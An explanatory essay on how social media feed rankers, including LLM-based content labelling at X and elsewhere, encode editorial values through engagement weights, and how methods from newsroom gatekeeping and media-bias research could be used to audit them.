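# What values an LLM feed ranker encodes and how they could be audited

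## How does a feed ranker work, and in what sense can it have values?

A feed ranker is software that scores and orders the posts a person sees on a social media or news service. Platforms use one because people follow more than they can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites this figure as proof that some kind of selection had become unavoidable. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. Most large platforms now estimate how likely each user is to click, like, reply to or share each post, and put the posts with the highest estimates near the top.

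More recently, some platforms have added large language models, which can read a post and grade its quality or tone before anyone has reacted to it. The model then does part of an editor's work, and people want to know what it favours. It is easier to decide whether software can meaningfully favour anything once we know how a ranker works.

### One post's way through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to study because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a paying subscriber's reply through the September 2025 release to a viewer who does not follow that subscriber.

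When the viewer opens the app, the system gathers a candidate pool of about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. Others, including the reply, come from a service that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The later steps can rank only the posts in this pool.

Filters then drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts the viewer has already seen. Other services add information to each remaining post: the author's subscription status and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests. If a switch is on, they also add labels or scores that come from X's language model, Grok, and that later steps may use.

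Next, a model predicts 15 probabilities for the reply, one for each kind of engagement, and the system combines them into a single score. It multiplies that score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the author, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. Both multipliers are defaults in the public code, and X can run different values. If X has switched them on, four further filters then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

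Many platforms also re-rank posts before assembling the feed. Scoring treats each post in isolation, so ten posts about one outrage could take the top ten places. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe re-ranking as the fix and give the example of Instagram's Explore page, which penalises successive posts from the same author. They pieced together the same outline for all the major platforms from company blogs, papers and leaked documents. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a current process that fits this outline, in which a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts, heavier models score them, and a last step keeps the mix of formats varied.

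### The score

The core of the scoring step is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The sum includes likes, replies, shares and any other actions the platform counts. Some weights are negative. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists blocking, muting and reporting among the actions that push a post down. Production formulas often have hundreds of further terms, but this sum mostly determines the order of posts. Twitter became the first major platform to publish its version in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

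In an invented example with two posts and two actions, one post is a photograph of a bridge at sunset and the other is a complaint about new parking charges. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge photograph | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Parking complaint | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

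With equal weights, the bridge comes first. If the reply weight is raised to 5, the complaint overtakes it, even though the posts, the reader and the predictions are unchanged. The two tie at a reply weight of 2, where both score 0.12. The reply weight therefore sets how many expected likes the platform will give up for one expected reply. In this simple formula, only the ratio of the two weights matters, since doubling both would leave the order unchanged.

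Somebody has to pick that rate. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies adjust the weights as priorities change, while others let an algorithm search for the weights that best serve a single overriding measure such as retention. Redesigning the app can also force a change in the weights. If the like button gets bigger, people press it more, and each like is weaker evidence that they valued the post.

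### Engagement, stated preference and model judgment

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow written instructions. Its input and output can be plain text, so an engineer can give it a post and a question ("How informative is this, from 0 to 10?") and use the numerical answer in a ranking formula. The model can score a post that nobody has seen yet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used a model this way for research in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked Twitter users what emotions and hostility each tweet's author expressed, put the same questions to GPT-4, and reached qualitatively the same results with either set of labels. The results agreed in aggregate, so a model could still misread many individual posts.

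A ranker can therefore order posts by what users do, what they say they want, or how a model judges the content. These signals can conflict for a single post. A reader may reply angrily to the parking complaint, then say in a survey that they want to see fewer posts like it. An LLM may also have labelled the post "informative" because it quotes the new charges, without the reader knowing.

The main advantage of engagement signals is their quantity. Narayanan quotes YouTube engineers who chose to train on viewing behaviour because they had orders of magnitude more of it than of ratings or survey answers. But he thinks quick reactions capture impulse better than considered judgment. Stated preferences are closer to considered judgment. Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users individual tweets and asked whether they wanted to see more like each one. The users did not prefer the political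 tweets that the engagement ranking had picked for them. Economists have traditionally distrusted such answers, since people may not act on them or may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Such answers are also scarce, and platforms that use them mostly train a model to predict what a user would have answered.

Model judgments are plentiful and fast, but they are difficult to examine because the criterion is inside the model. Bekavac and Mayer found labels for "slop" and "low quality" in X's code, which only receives the model's judgments, but they found no definition of either label anywhere in the release.

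A feed ranker can combine several signals in one formula. In *Bonsai* (2025), a research system for building personal feeds, an LLM judges whether a post fits what the user asked for and how much priority it should get. The program then combines that ranking with recency and popularity, using weights the user sets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) goes further and describes a system that ranks posts by the human values they express, such as humility or achievement, with weights taken from a survey of the user. But the system only reorders posts that X's own feed has already chosen, so engagement still determines which posts are available.

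A feed can use a language model without ranking posts on the model's judgment. X's 2026 code scores posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, that X adapted from Grok. This network outputs the probability that a user will like, reply to or block a post, so the feed still ranks on engagement. A separate service in the same release classifies content, for example as spam.

### Editorial values without beliefs

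An editorial value is a consistent tendency to favour one property of content over another when both compete for the same place. In the parking example, the ranker favours replies at the expense of likes whenever the reply weight is above 2. One can find such a value by looking at what the ranker moves up and down, without assuming that the software has opinions about conversation.

The word "compete" in the definition excludes cases like a feed full of football on the night of a cup final, which may show only that the pool was full of football. The word "consistent" excludes a single swap, which could be due to chance.

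*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) studied Bluesky, a network on which users can build and share their own feeds, and compared how feeds placed identical text posted by different accounts. In pairs, the better-placed copy got 66% of the exposure on average. Copies from authors whom a feed had not shown before tended to get less exposure than the other copy, and this happened 74% of the time even in the 746 pairs where the new author had more followers. None of 304 other features, such as images or hashtags, made a significant difference. These feeds therefore favour familiar authors, whether or not anyone wrote that down as a rule. The evidence is observational, so the cause might be some unrecorded trait that correlates with an author's history.

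This definition doesn't distinguish a deliberate policy from an accident. A ranker that rewards replies will lift quarrelsome posts merely because quarrels attract replies, whereas a person who values something can give reasons for it. One may therefore object that the definition is too thin to deserve the word "value". But an outsider can check claims that use it, and questions of blame can wait until someone has established the pattern.

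LLMs complicate the search because the trade-off can now lie either in the weight the formula gives a label such as "informative" or in how the model assigns that label. If a model labelled posts with statistics as informative more readily than first-hand accounts of the same event, the formula would favour statistics over testimony, and inspecting the formula's weights would not reveal this.

### What companies declare, write, show and cause

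Arguments about "the values of the algorithm" often conflate what a company says it wants, what its engineers put into code or prompts, what appears on people's screens, and what happens to the people who read it.

Facebook's 2018 overhaul shows how a ranker's stated aim, its formula and its effects can differ. The company said it would promote "meaningful social interactions", with more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Its engineers wrote a weighted sum in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, according to documents leaked by Frances Haugen, which Narayanan uses to reconstruct the episode. By 2019 Facebook had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects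 that this also favoured divisive posts, since they reliably draw comments, but he has seen no document that settles the question.

None of this establishes that readers became angrier or more divided. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) cites an experiment that moved Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed. Engagement fell, and the researchers detected no change in polarisation. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports research with nearly 5,000 X users, which found that switching on the algorithmic feed may move political opinions in a conservative direction and that the shift persists after users return to a time-ordered feed. Inspecting the current feed therefore could not reveal this lasting effect.

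Declared and written values can differ without any secrecy. Meta states on its public page that Facebook orders posts by what each user will find "most valuable and relevant". The same page lists predictions that go into this, including the odds that a user will scroll past a post, open it full-screen or look up who liked it. Code may also contain parts that do nothing. X's 2025 release includes a label for a post's political leaning, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or score in that release that uses it.

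### Why time order is not neutral

A newest-first feed also follows a ranking rule, one that favors accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline for judging what another ranker changes. In Pisani and colleagues' formula for time order, a followed account's share of a user's views equals its share of all posts from the accounts that user follows. If someone follows a friend who posts once a day and a news outlet that posts forty times a day, 40 of every 41 views go to the outlet. When Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, they estimated that visibility under the platform's own ranking also rose with posting, but less than proportionally. In their model, switching to time order would therefore increase the advantage of posting more.

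Even a lottery favours some posts or accounts over others. If posts are drawn at random, every post has the same chance of being shown, so people who post often get more exposure. Drawing accounts at random gives every account the same chance, but then each post by someone who rarely posts is more likely to appear than one by someone who posts often. Unless everyone posts equally often, no rule can give both every post and every account an equal chance.

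A time-ordered feed also reflects earlier recommendations, because it shows posts from accounts a person follows, and people find many of those accounts through recommendations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023) simulated 100 accounts with interchangeable interests and gave an arbitrary few of them a boost in the ranking. In each of 50 rounds, every account had a 5% chance of following each account it was shown. Lum and Lazovich then measured amplification, which they defined as the exposure the boosted accounts got from the ranker divided by what they would have got under time order. They found no amplification, even though the boost was still running at the same strength, because the follow lists now had the same bias. If they had used follow lists formed without the boost, they would have measured about four times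 the exposure for a large boost.

Real users do not follow at random, as Lum and Lazovich acknowledge, so the size of the error on a real platform is unknown. A chronological feed is still a useful baseline because its rule can be stated in one line and anyone can apply it. But measuring amplification against it compares the ranker's preferences with those reflected in the chronological feed, which the ranker may have partly shaped earlier.

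## What did research on human editors learn about finding the values behind a selection?

Newspaper researchers ran into the baseline problem decades before anyone ranked a feed. A front page shows what an editor chose, but you can't infer the editor's preferences from it without knowing what else the editor could have printed. Scholars call this field gatekeeping research, after the psychologist Kurt Lewin's term "gatekeeper" for whoever decides what passes a point in a channel. Lewin's first gatekeepers were housewives deciding which food reached the family table. David Manning White, a journalism professor, applied the idea to a newspaper.

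### A week of rejected copy

*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950) examines how the wire editor of a morning paper in a Midwestern city chose stories. The editor, whom White calls "Mr. Gates", filled the front page with national and world news from three agencies. For a week in February 1949, he kept every story he rejected. After finishing his pages each night, he wrote on each rejected story why he had turned it down. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,000 column inches he received, about a tenth.

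White counted 423 notes in which Mr. Gates dismissed the story itself as dull, trivial, "propaganda" or, in one case, "too Red". In another 910, he gave practical reasons for rejecting the story, and 640 of those cited a lack of space. The later a story arrived in the evening, the more often he wrote that he had no room for it, so what 30,000 families read the next day depended partly on when stories arrived.

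White concluded that news selection was "highly subjective", but by his own count nearly half of Mr. Gates's notes were about space, which fits that conclusion badly. The notes are also weak evidence of why he rejected stories. On one evening, all three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal criticised their reporting of a trial. Mr. Gates rejected it first as propaganda, then for lack of space and as "pure propaganda", and the third time with only the words "Would pass".

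Mr. Gates also told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way". That seems consistent with the printed pages, where human interest took up more space than any other category. But by White's count, Mr. Gates printed only 7% of the human interest copy he received, the lowest rate for any category, compared with 31% of the science copy. The low rate may reflect an oversupply, since human interest made up a third of the wire copy and the agencies duplicated each other. Still, White needed the rejected copy to discover it, because neither Mr. Gates's account nor the printed paper suggested it.

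White himself had once given a misleading reason for his editing. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, quote his recollection of a summer on a copy desk in Peoria, where he kept shortening the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative. When the managing editor noticed, White pointed to a passage that might offend the town's Catholics, and the editor let the matter drop. White later decided that his own liberal politics had "undoubtedly" affected the cuts. The reason he gave the editor was plausible and may have been partly true.

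### Taste, supply and routine

Other researchers soon doubted that personal taste explained much. Walter Gieber studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956 and, as White reports, found them "passive", making no truly critical examination of what the agencies sent. Gieber got the same result in Indiana. By 1974, Dimmick's *The Gate Keeper* described a field that had widened from the biases of individual editors to the organisations they worked in.

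If editors are passive, the mix of news they print should resemble the mix the wire agencies send. Later researchers reanalyzed Mr. Gates's figures and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between how much the agencies sent in each category and how much he used. When another researcher repeated the study with the same man 17 years later, the correlation was 0.80. But agency staff and newspaper editors might agree about what matters, which would produce the same resemblance without any copying.

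Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, separated the two explanations by changing the supply. They gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two files of 98 opening paragraphs and asked them to pick 21 stories from each. One file held equal numbers of stories from seven categories, while the other copied the uneven mix of a real wire. They used a panel's ratings of every story to make the two files about equally newsworthy within each category.

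| Category | Equal file: offered | Equal file: chosen | Uneven file: offered | Uneven file: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
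| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

Across the seven categories, the editors' choices from one file were virtually unrelated to their choices from the other. Editors with a fixed idea of the right mix would have chosen much the same mix from both. With the uneven file, their choices mostly followed the proportions in the file. Whitney and Becker concluded that editors take the agencies' proportions as a cue and that shared news values explain little.

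Seven categories are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the table also shows preferences that persisted when the file changed. Both times, international stories' share of the selection was only 55% to 61% of their share of the file, while national stories' share of the selection exceeded their share of the file. Those two tendencies are consistent enough to count as editorial values, but the apparent preference for political news is not, because it disappeared when the supply changed.

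A newsroom's routines can also reflect the values of a publisher who never edits the copy. *Social Control in the Newsroom*, a 1955 study by the sociologist and former reporter Warren Breed, examined how this happens. A publisher has the nominal right to set policy but still has to get staff to follow it, and openly ordering them to slant the news would breach the norms of journalism. Breed drew on interviews with 120 newsmen, mostly in the American Northeast, and found that they learned policy indirectly, from the phrases editors struck out, an occasional reprimand and the house newsletter. At his own former paper, a colleague had told him to open a report on a patriotic rally with bands playing and flags flying, and the next year he gave a younger reporter the same advice. According to Reese and Ballinger, some reporters resisted by exaggerating the approved style until it became mockery.

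In 2001, Pamela Shoemaker and colleagues compared the effects of newsroom routine and reporters' personal backgrounds on newspaper coverage of bills in the US Congress. They asked editors how newsworthy each bill was and asked the reporters about their politics, education and experience. Only newsworthiness had a significant effect on how much coverage a bill got.

Shoemaker and Tim Vos later sorted the influences on selection into five levels: the individual, the routines of the work, the organisation, outside institutions such as advertisers and governments, and the social system with its prevailing ideology. The scheme is useful mainly as a check on quick explanations. When Mr. Gates wrote "too Red" on a story in 1949, he may have been expressing a private dislike, his publisher's policy or the mood of the early Cold War. Any of these could lead to the same rejection, so identifying the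 value behind it doesn't show where that value came from.

### What makes an event news?

Other researchers looked for what the chosen stories have in common. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge (1965) studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed 12 "news factors". An event is more likely to become news if, among other things, it is sudden, large, unambiguous, unexpected or negative, if it involves elite countries or people, or if it can be seen as the work of specific people.

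Galtung and Ruge's hypotheses about how the factors combine look a little like a ranking formula. An event that satisfies more factors is more likely to be reported. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, and an event that satisfies almost none stays out of the paper. But Galtung and Ruge gave no weights, so we can't use their theory to work out how much suddenness makes up for a lack of famous people. The theory also came from published stories, which makes it hard to tell whether editors prefer conflict or news agencies send them many stories about it.

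Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the list on three British national newspapers in 2001 and had to revise it, adding celebrity, good news and the newspaper's own agenda. In a further revision, published online in 2016, they added "shareability", or how likely people are to share a story on social media. By then, human editors were deciding what counted as news partly by predicting engagement.

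Herbert Gans studied the assumptions about society that run through news reporting, rather than the features of events that news factors describe. For *Deciding What's News* (1979), he observed journalists at two American television networks and two newsmagazines and examined their output for these assumptions. He listed eight "enduring values": ethnocentrism, altruistic democracy, responsible capitalism, small-town pastoralism, individualism, moderatism, social order and national leadership. A corruption story illustrates altruistic democracy even if it contains no opinion, because it is news only if everyone involved assumes that officials should serve the public. Moderatism shows in the suspicion with which journalists report extremes of any kind.

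Such values are easy to overlook because most of the audience shares them, and a search for left-right bias would miss nearly all of them. The method's weakness is that Gans inferred the values by interpretation, so another reader might have drawn up a different list.

Judgments of newsworthiness may themselves be politically biased. In *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias* (2018), Pashler and Heriot found that people rate a story as more newsworthy when it gives their own political side ammunition. They point out that rules such as seeking comment from both sides apply only after someone has decided to cover a story. If journalists share this bias, a politically motivated choice could pass as an ordinary news judgment, and Shoemaker's comparison of newsworthiness with personal politics would separate the two less clearly than it appears to.

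### Measuring slant from what appears in print

News outlets have no voting records, so Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo (2005) estimated their political positions from the think tanks and policy groups they cited. They counted how often each outlet cited these groups and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, already scored the members from 0 to 100 based on their votes. An outlet that cited one group twice as often as another got the score estimated for a politician who did the same. Of 20 outlets, 18 scored to the left of the average member of Congress.

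The method assumes that reporters and politicians cite a group for the same reasons. A senator wants support for an argument, but a reporter may want whichever group has the best data or is easiest to reach. If those groups happen to lean one way, ordinary reporting will register as slant. Groseclose and Milyo's own results oddly placed the American Civil Liberties Union slightly right of centre, because conservatives had often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill. Nyhan (2012), who criticised their work, does not dispute that outlets have different slants, but attributes the differences largely to economic factors, such as consumer demand and competition between outlets.

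Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) measured newspapers' slant by their language instead of their citations. They searched the Congressional Record for phrases that one party used far more than the other, such as "death tax", the Republican term for what Democrats called the "estate tax". They then estimated which politicians' wording each of more than 400 daily newspapers most resembled. A paper's slant closely followed the politics of its likely readers, and the identity of its owner explained little. A measurable slant can therefore reflect a paper's market more than anyone's convictions.

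Phrase counts are easy to compute, but they ignore context. A newspaper that quotes a senator on the "death tax" to rebut him gets the same count as one that has adopted the term. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Media Bias Detector*, raise this problem with keyword methods generally and use large language models to avoid it. Their system captures news homepages five times a day, a model labels the tone, topic and political lean of each prominent article, and people check a sample of the labels. In more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers in 2024, headlines often leaned more Republican than the text beneath them, a difference that a single score per outlet would have hidden.

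Reading the published coverage more closely does not reveal which stories were left out. Haider and colleagues say that selection bias is hard to detect because the neglected issues are missing from the coverage. Suppose a newspaper prints 30 stories about one party and 20 about another. Those counts alone don't show whether the editor favored the first party. If the parties generated 300 and 200 usable stories, the editor printed a tenth of each and showed no preference. If they generated 200 each, the first party's stories were 50% more likely to be printed.

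### Offering journalists the same story

Researchers sometimes have a record of the material editors chose from. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* (2017) compared 1,496 press releases from Austrian parties during an election campaign with 6,512 media reports. Outlets were more likely to pick up messages from parties their readers favoured, even after controlling for news value. But no coding scheme fully captures the differences between press releases, and one party may have had a better press office.

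An experimenter can remove that doubt by writing the story. Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles (2020) collected email addresses for more than 13,000 political journalists at American newspapers. As they explain in The Conversation's *Claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown*, they then emailed each one on behalf of a supposed candidate for the state legislature, asking for an interview. They randomly assigned each journalist a conservative or a progressive candidate. The two groups of journalists were therefore alike on average, and the story they were offered differed only in the candidate's politics, so any sizeable gap in replies would have shown a preference.

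Strong conservatives were only 0.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply than strong progressives, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog Hot Air's *Study* (2020). Only about 13% of the journalists answered the team's survey, so the researchers also estimated ideology from the accounts journalists followed on Twitter. That estimate put the average journalist to the left of Barack Obama. Yet the team reports in Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose* that liberal journalists did not favour liberal candidates, so inferring their selections from their opinions would have given the wrong answer.

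The survey alone could not have shown this. Journalists rated the importance of avoiding ideological bias at 8.5 out of 10, but Hassell said in Salon's *Not fake news* that a person's survey answer may be very different from what they do.

Replying to an email is an easy first step, and a reporter who replies may still write no story or a hostile one. The team checked tone separately in coverage of Donald Trump's first 100 days and found only small differences between liberal and conservative papers. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Hassell (2018) reported the opposite result, that reporters showed more interest in candidates who shared their ideology and party. The published null result is the one to rely on, but the reversal makes a replication more valuable than usual.

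An experiment can also reveal a value that nobody had accused editors of holding. In *Were newspapers more interested in pro-Obama letters to the editor in 2008?*, Butler and Schofield sent letters supporting either Barack Obama or John McCain to 100 major American newspapers. The papers showed more interest in the McCain letters. They were also most likely to want a letter when it backed the candidate they had not endorsed, which looks like a preference for dissent. This preference would have been hard to detect by counting published letters, because nobody outside a paper knows how many letters it received for each side.

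### From one wire desk to millions of feeds

For years, Facebook denied that its News Feed involved editorial choice. PressThink's *Facebook backs off on the View from Nowhere* (2016) quotes the company as saying in 2014 that it tried to see itself as "not editors", and as telling users in 2015 that they controlled the feed. In June 2016, Facebook published values for the feed in *Building a Better News Feed for You*, including that it should entertain, but insisted that the company was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about".

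DeVito (2017) looked for the values in Facebook's patents, press releases and filings with the US financial regulator, and found nine:

- friend relationships
- interests that users state explicitly
- users' earlier engagement
- preferences implied by their behaviour
- the age of a post
- the platform's own priorities
- relationships with pages
- negative preferences, such as hiding a post
- content quality

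Friend relationships also influenced the other eight values. Unlike Galtung and Ruge's factors, the values on this list hardly concern events. Only age and quality are properties of the post itself, and most of the others concern the user's ties and past behaviour. A report of a war could reach the top of a feed because a friend shared it, even without a rule about the importance of wars.

DeVito still relied on Facebook's own words, and a patent shows what a company has considered doing, not necessarily what it has done. Editors' stated reasons deserve the same caution. Meta now publishes some of the signals behind its predictions, including how many seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often they scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. These fit DeVito's list well, but a list of signals doesn't show how much each one counts. An LLM that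 grades posts can also write a reason for each grade, which is best treated like one of Mr. Gates's notes, as a lead to follow up.

The effect of a single property is easier to test in a ranker than in an editor. Hassell's team could hardly have sent each journalist two nearly identical emails without revealing the experiment, so they had to compare groups of journalists. Someone with access to a ranking model can score the same post twice with one property changed, and repeat the test thousands of times.

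Rejected items are also easier for a platform to keep. It could save the candidate pool behind every feed, which would give it a complete record of what the ranker rejected. Outsiders usually see only the finished feed. Even the full pool would not be enough, because it has already been filtered, just as Mr. Gates's copy had been before it reached him.

Newsroom routines carry over almost directly to feed rankers. The 48-hour cutoff and the penalty for replies in X's code narrow the selection, as "no space" did on the wire desk, and neither depends on a view about any particular post. A model trained on people's ratings can also learn a policy from many corrections, as reporters did in Breed's account, with no written rule for anyone to inspect.

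A single LLM ranker lacks the variety of many separate editors. In Whitney and Becker's equal file, the 46 editors together chose 92 of the 98 stories, although each could take only 21. If they had all applied the same policy, 77 stories would have gone unused. Personalisation reduces this problem, since one policy can pick different posts for different people. But if the policy undervalues some property, such as an unfamiliar author, posts with that property are at a disadvantage in every feed it ranks, and no other editor can select them.

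## What values does ranking by engagement carry?

A feed that ranks by engagement applies much the same policy to everyone, because all users share one set of weights. On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it was using. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code and hoped to build a system people like, trust and feel is fair (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*, 2026). The published weights apply to things the viewer might do next, such as replying or blocking the author, and none applies to fairness or trust. Auditors have to infer any editorial values in the formula from how much weight it gives each action relative to the others.

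### X's weights as exchange rates

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights. The last column below shows how much the probability of a like would have to change to move a post's score as much as a 1-in-1,000 chance of each action.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent change in like probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open an external link | 0.2 | +0.04 |
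| Like | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Repost | 1 | +0.20 |
| Reply | 5 | +1.00 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | +4.00 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −6.24 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −8.64 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −11.76 |
| Report the post | −234 | −46.80 |

If the model predicts a 1-in-1,000 chance that a viewer will press "not interested", the score falls by 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.0432. A like has a weight of 0.5, so the predicted probability of a like would have to rise by 0.0432 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0864, or 8.64 percentage points, to offset this.

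For the invented posts from earlier, X's weights for likes and replies give the bridge photograph a score of 0.10 and the parking complaint 0.22, so the complaint comes first. If the model also predicts a 3-in-1,000 chance that the viewer will press "not interested" on the complaint, its score falls to 0.09 and the photograph moves ahead.

At these rates the formula favours posts that people share or reply to over posts they only like. One extra percentage point of reply probability is worth ten points of like probability, and one point of copied-link probability is worth forty. A post earns very little for sending a reader to an article elsewhere. The formula also leaves out effects on anyone but the viewer, so a false rumour that its readers enjoy and forward is not penalised, although a separate filter may still remove it.

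The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes and reports a post has already received. Some readers of the code misunderstood this, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. X added a note on 14 August explaining the mistake. Past reactions can influence the weighted sum only by changing what the model predicts. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that a wave of reports could still affect a post through moderation or spam systems.

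X's note also explains why the negative weights are so large. On average, the probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. Even with a weight 468 times as large, the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds. A large weight can therefore make up for an action's rarity without meaning that X strongly dislikes the action. The same applies to the large positive weight on copied links.

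The weights determine exactly how much a change in a prediction changes a post's score, but each action's effect on the order of a real feed also depends on how much the predictions vary from post to post. Suppose report probabilities in someone's candidate pool run from 0.001% to 0.003%, while like probabilities run from 1% to 10%. Moving from the lowest report probability to the highest then changes the score less than a one-percentage-point change in like probability does, so predicted likes will affect the order far more despite their tiny weight.

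Some of X's numbers are easier to read as deliberate editorial choices. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. For a post with a 2% chance of a reply, this bonus raises the score as much as a 60-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like. The bonus does little for a friend's post that the viewer is predicted to ignore, so it rewards conversation between acquaintances more than friendship itself. The code can also lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place. That rule works against the advantage for familiar authors that appeared in the Bluesky feeds.

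X has kept adjusting the weights. By early December 2026, the weight on "not interested" had reportedly gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps, but the penalty had become milder relative to likes because the weight on a like had reportedly risen proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. A 1-in-1,000 chance of "not interested" now cancels about 7.9 percentage points of like probability, down from 8.64. The copied-link weight reportedly stayed at 20, yet its value fell from 40 likes to about 28, a change that anyone tracking only the adjusted weights would miss.

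### Facebook's reshare weight

Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" overhaul is the best-known case of a ranking weight having editorial effects that the company had not planned. In the terms of the table above, the original reshare weight made one extra percentage point of reshare probability worth 30 points of like probability. Facebook cut the weight in 2020, which reduced this to 1.5 points.

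Outrage and misinformation gained reach under the weight, though nothing in it referred to either. The editorial value came from the weight combined with the habits of Facebook's users, so no one could have found it in 2018 by reading the formula alone. Publishers can add to this effect by producing more of whatever ranks highly.

Twitter's 2023 formula had a similar emphasis. Messing (2023) reports in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. A reply that the tweet's author then answered was worth 75 retweets. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found these numbers, thought the formula "very similar" to Facebook's. X's August 2026 weight for a reply is much lower, at ten likes. Some of the drop could come from changes in how the models predict engagement, so it doesn't necessarily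 mean that X now values replies a fifth as much as it did.

### What engagement ranking promoted

Researchers have compared engagement-ranked feeds on Twitter and X with what users would have seen without that ranking. The studies below all observed systems that predate the August 2026 weights, and the platform changed a good deal between studies.

The oldest evidence predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2021) examined the ranked feed that the company introduced in 2016. The study found that the feed already prioritised right-wing content, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Musk's ownership therefore can't fully explain a rightward tilt on X.

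Milli and colleagues observed Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023. For each of their 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than tweets in the time-ordered feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (calculated from the time-ordered feed). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 higher. Users also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed. They reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to come back.

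Gauthier and colleagues studied X between July and September 2023, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed.

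| Share of posts | Time-ordered feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The tilt towards conservative posts has had most of the attention, but the fall in news is much larger. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, so someone who counted only the algorithmic feed might have concluded that X favoured liberals. The time-ordered feed provides a baseline for comparison, as Mr. Gates's rejected copy did, though an imperfect one.

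None of the 2023 weights that Messing describes refers to news. People may like and reply to activists more readily than reporters. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the time-ordered one, which fits that explanation. But the experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't show which part of the system pushed the news down.

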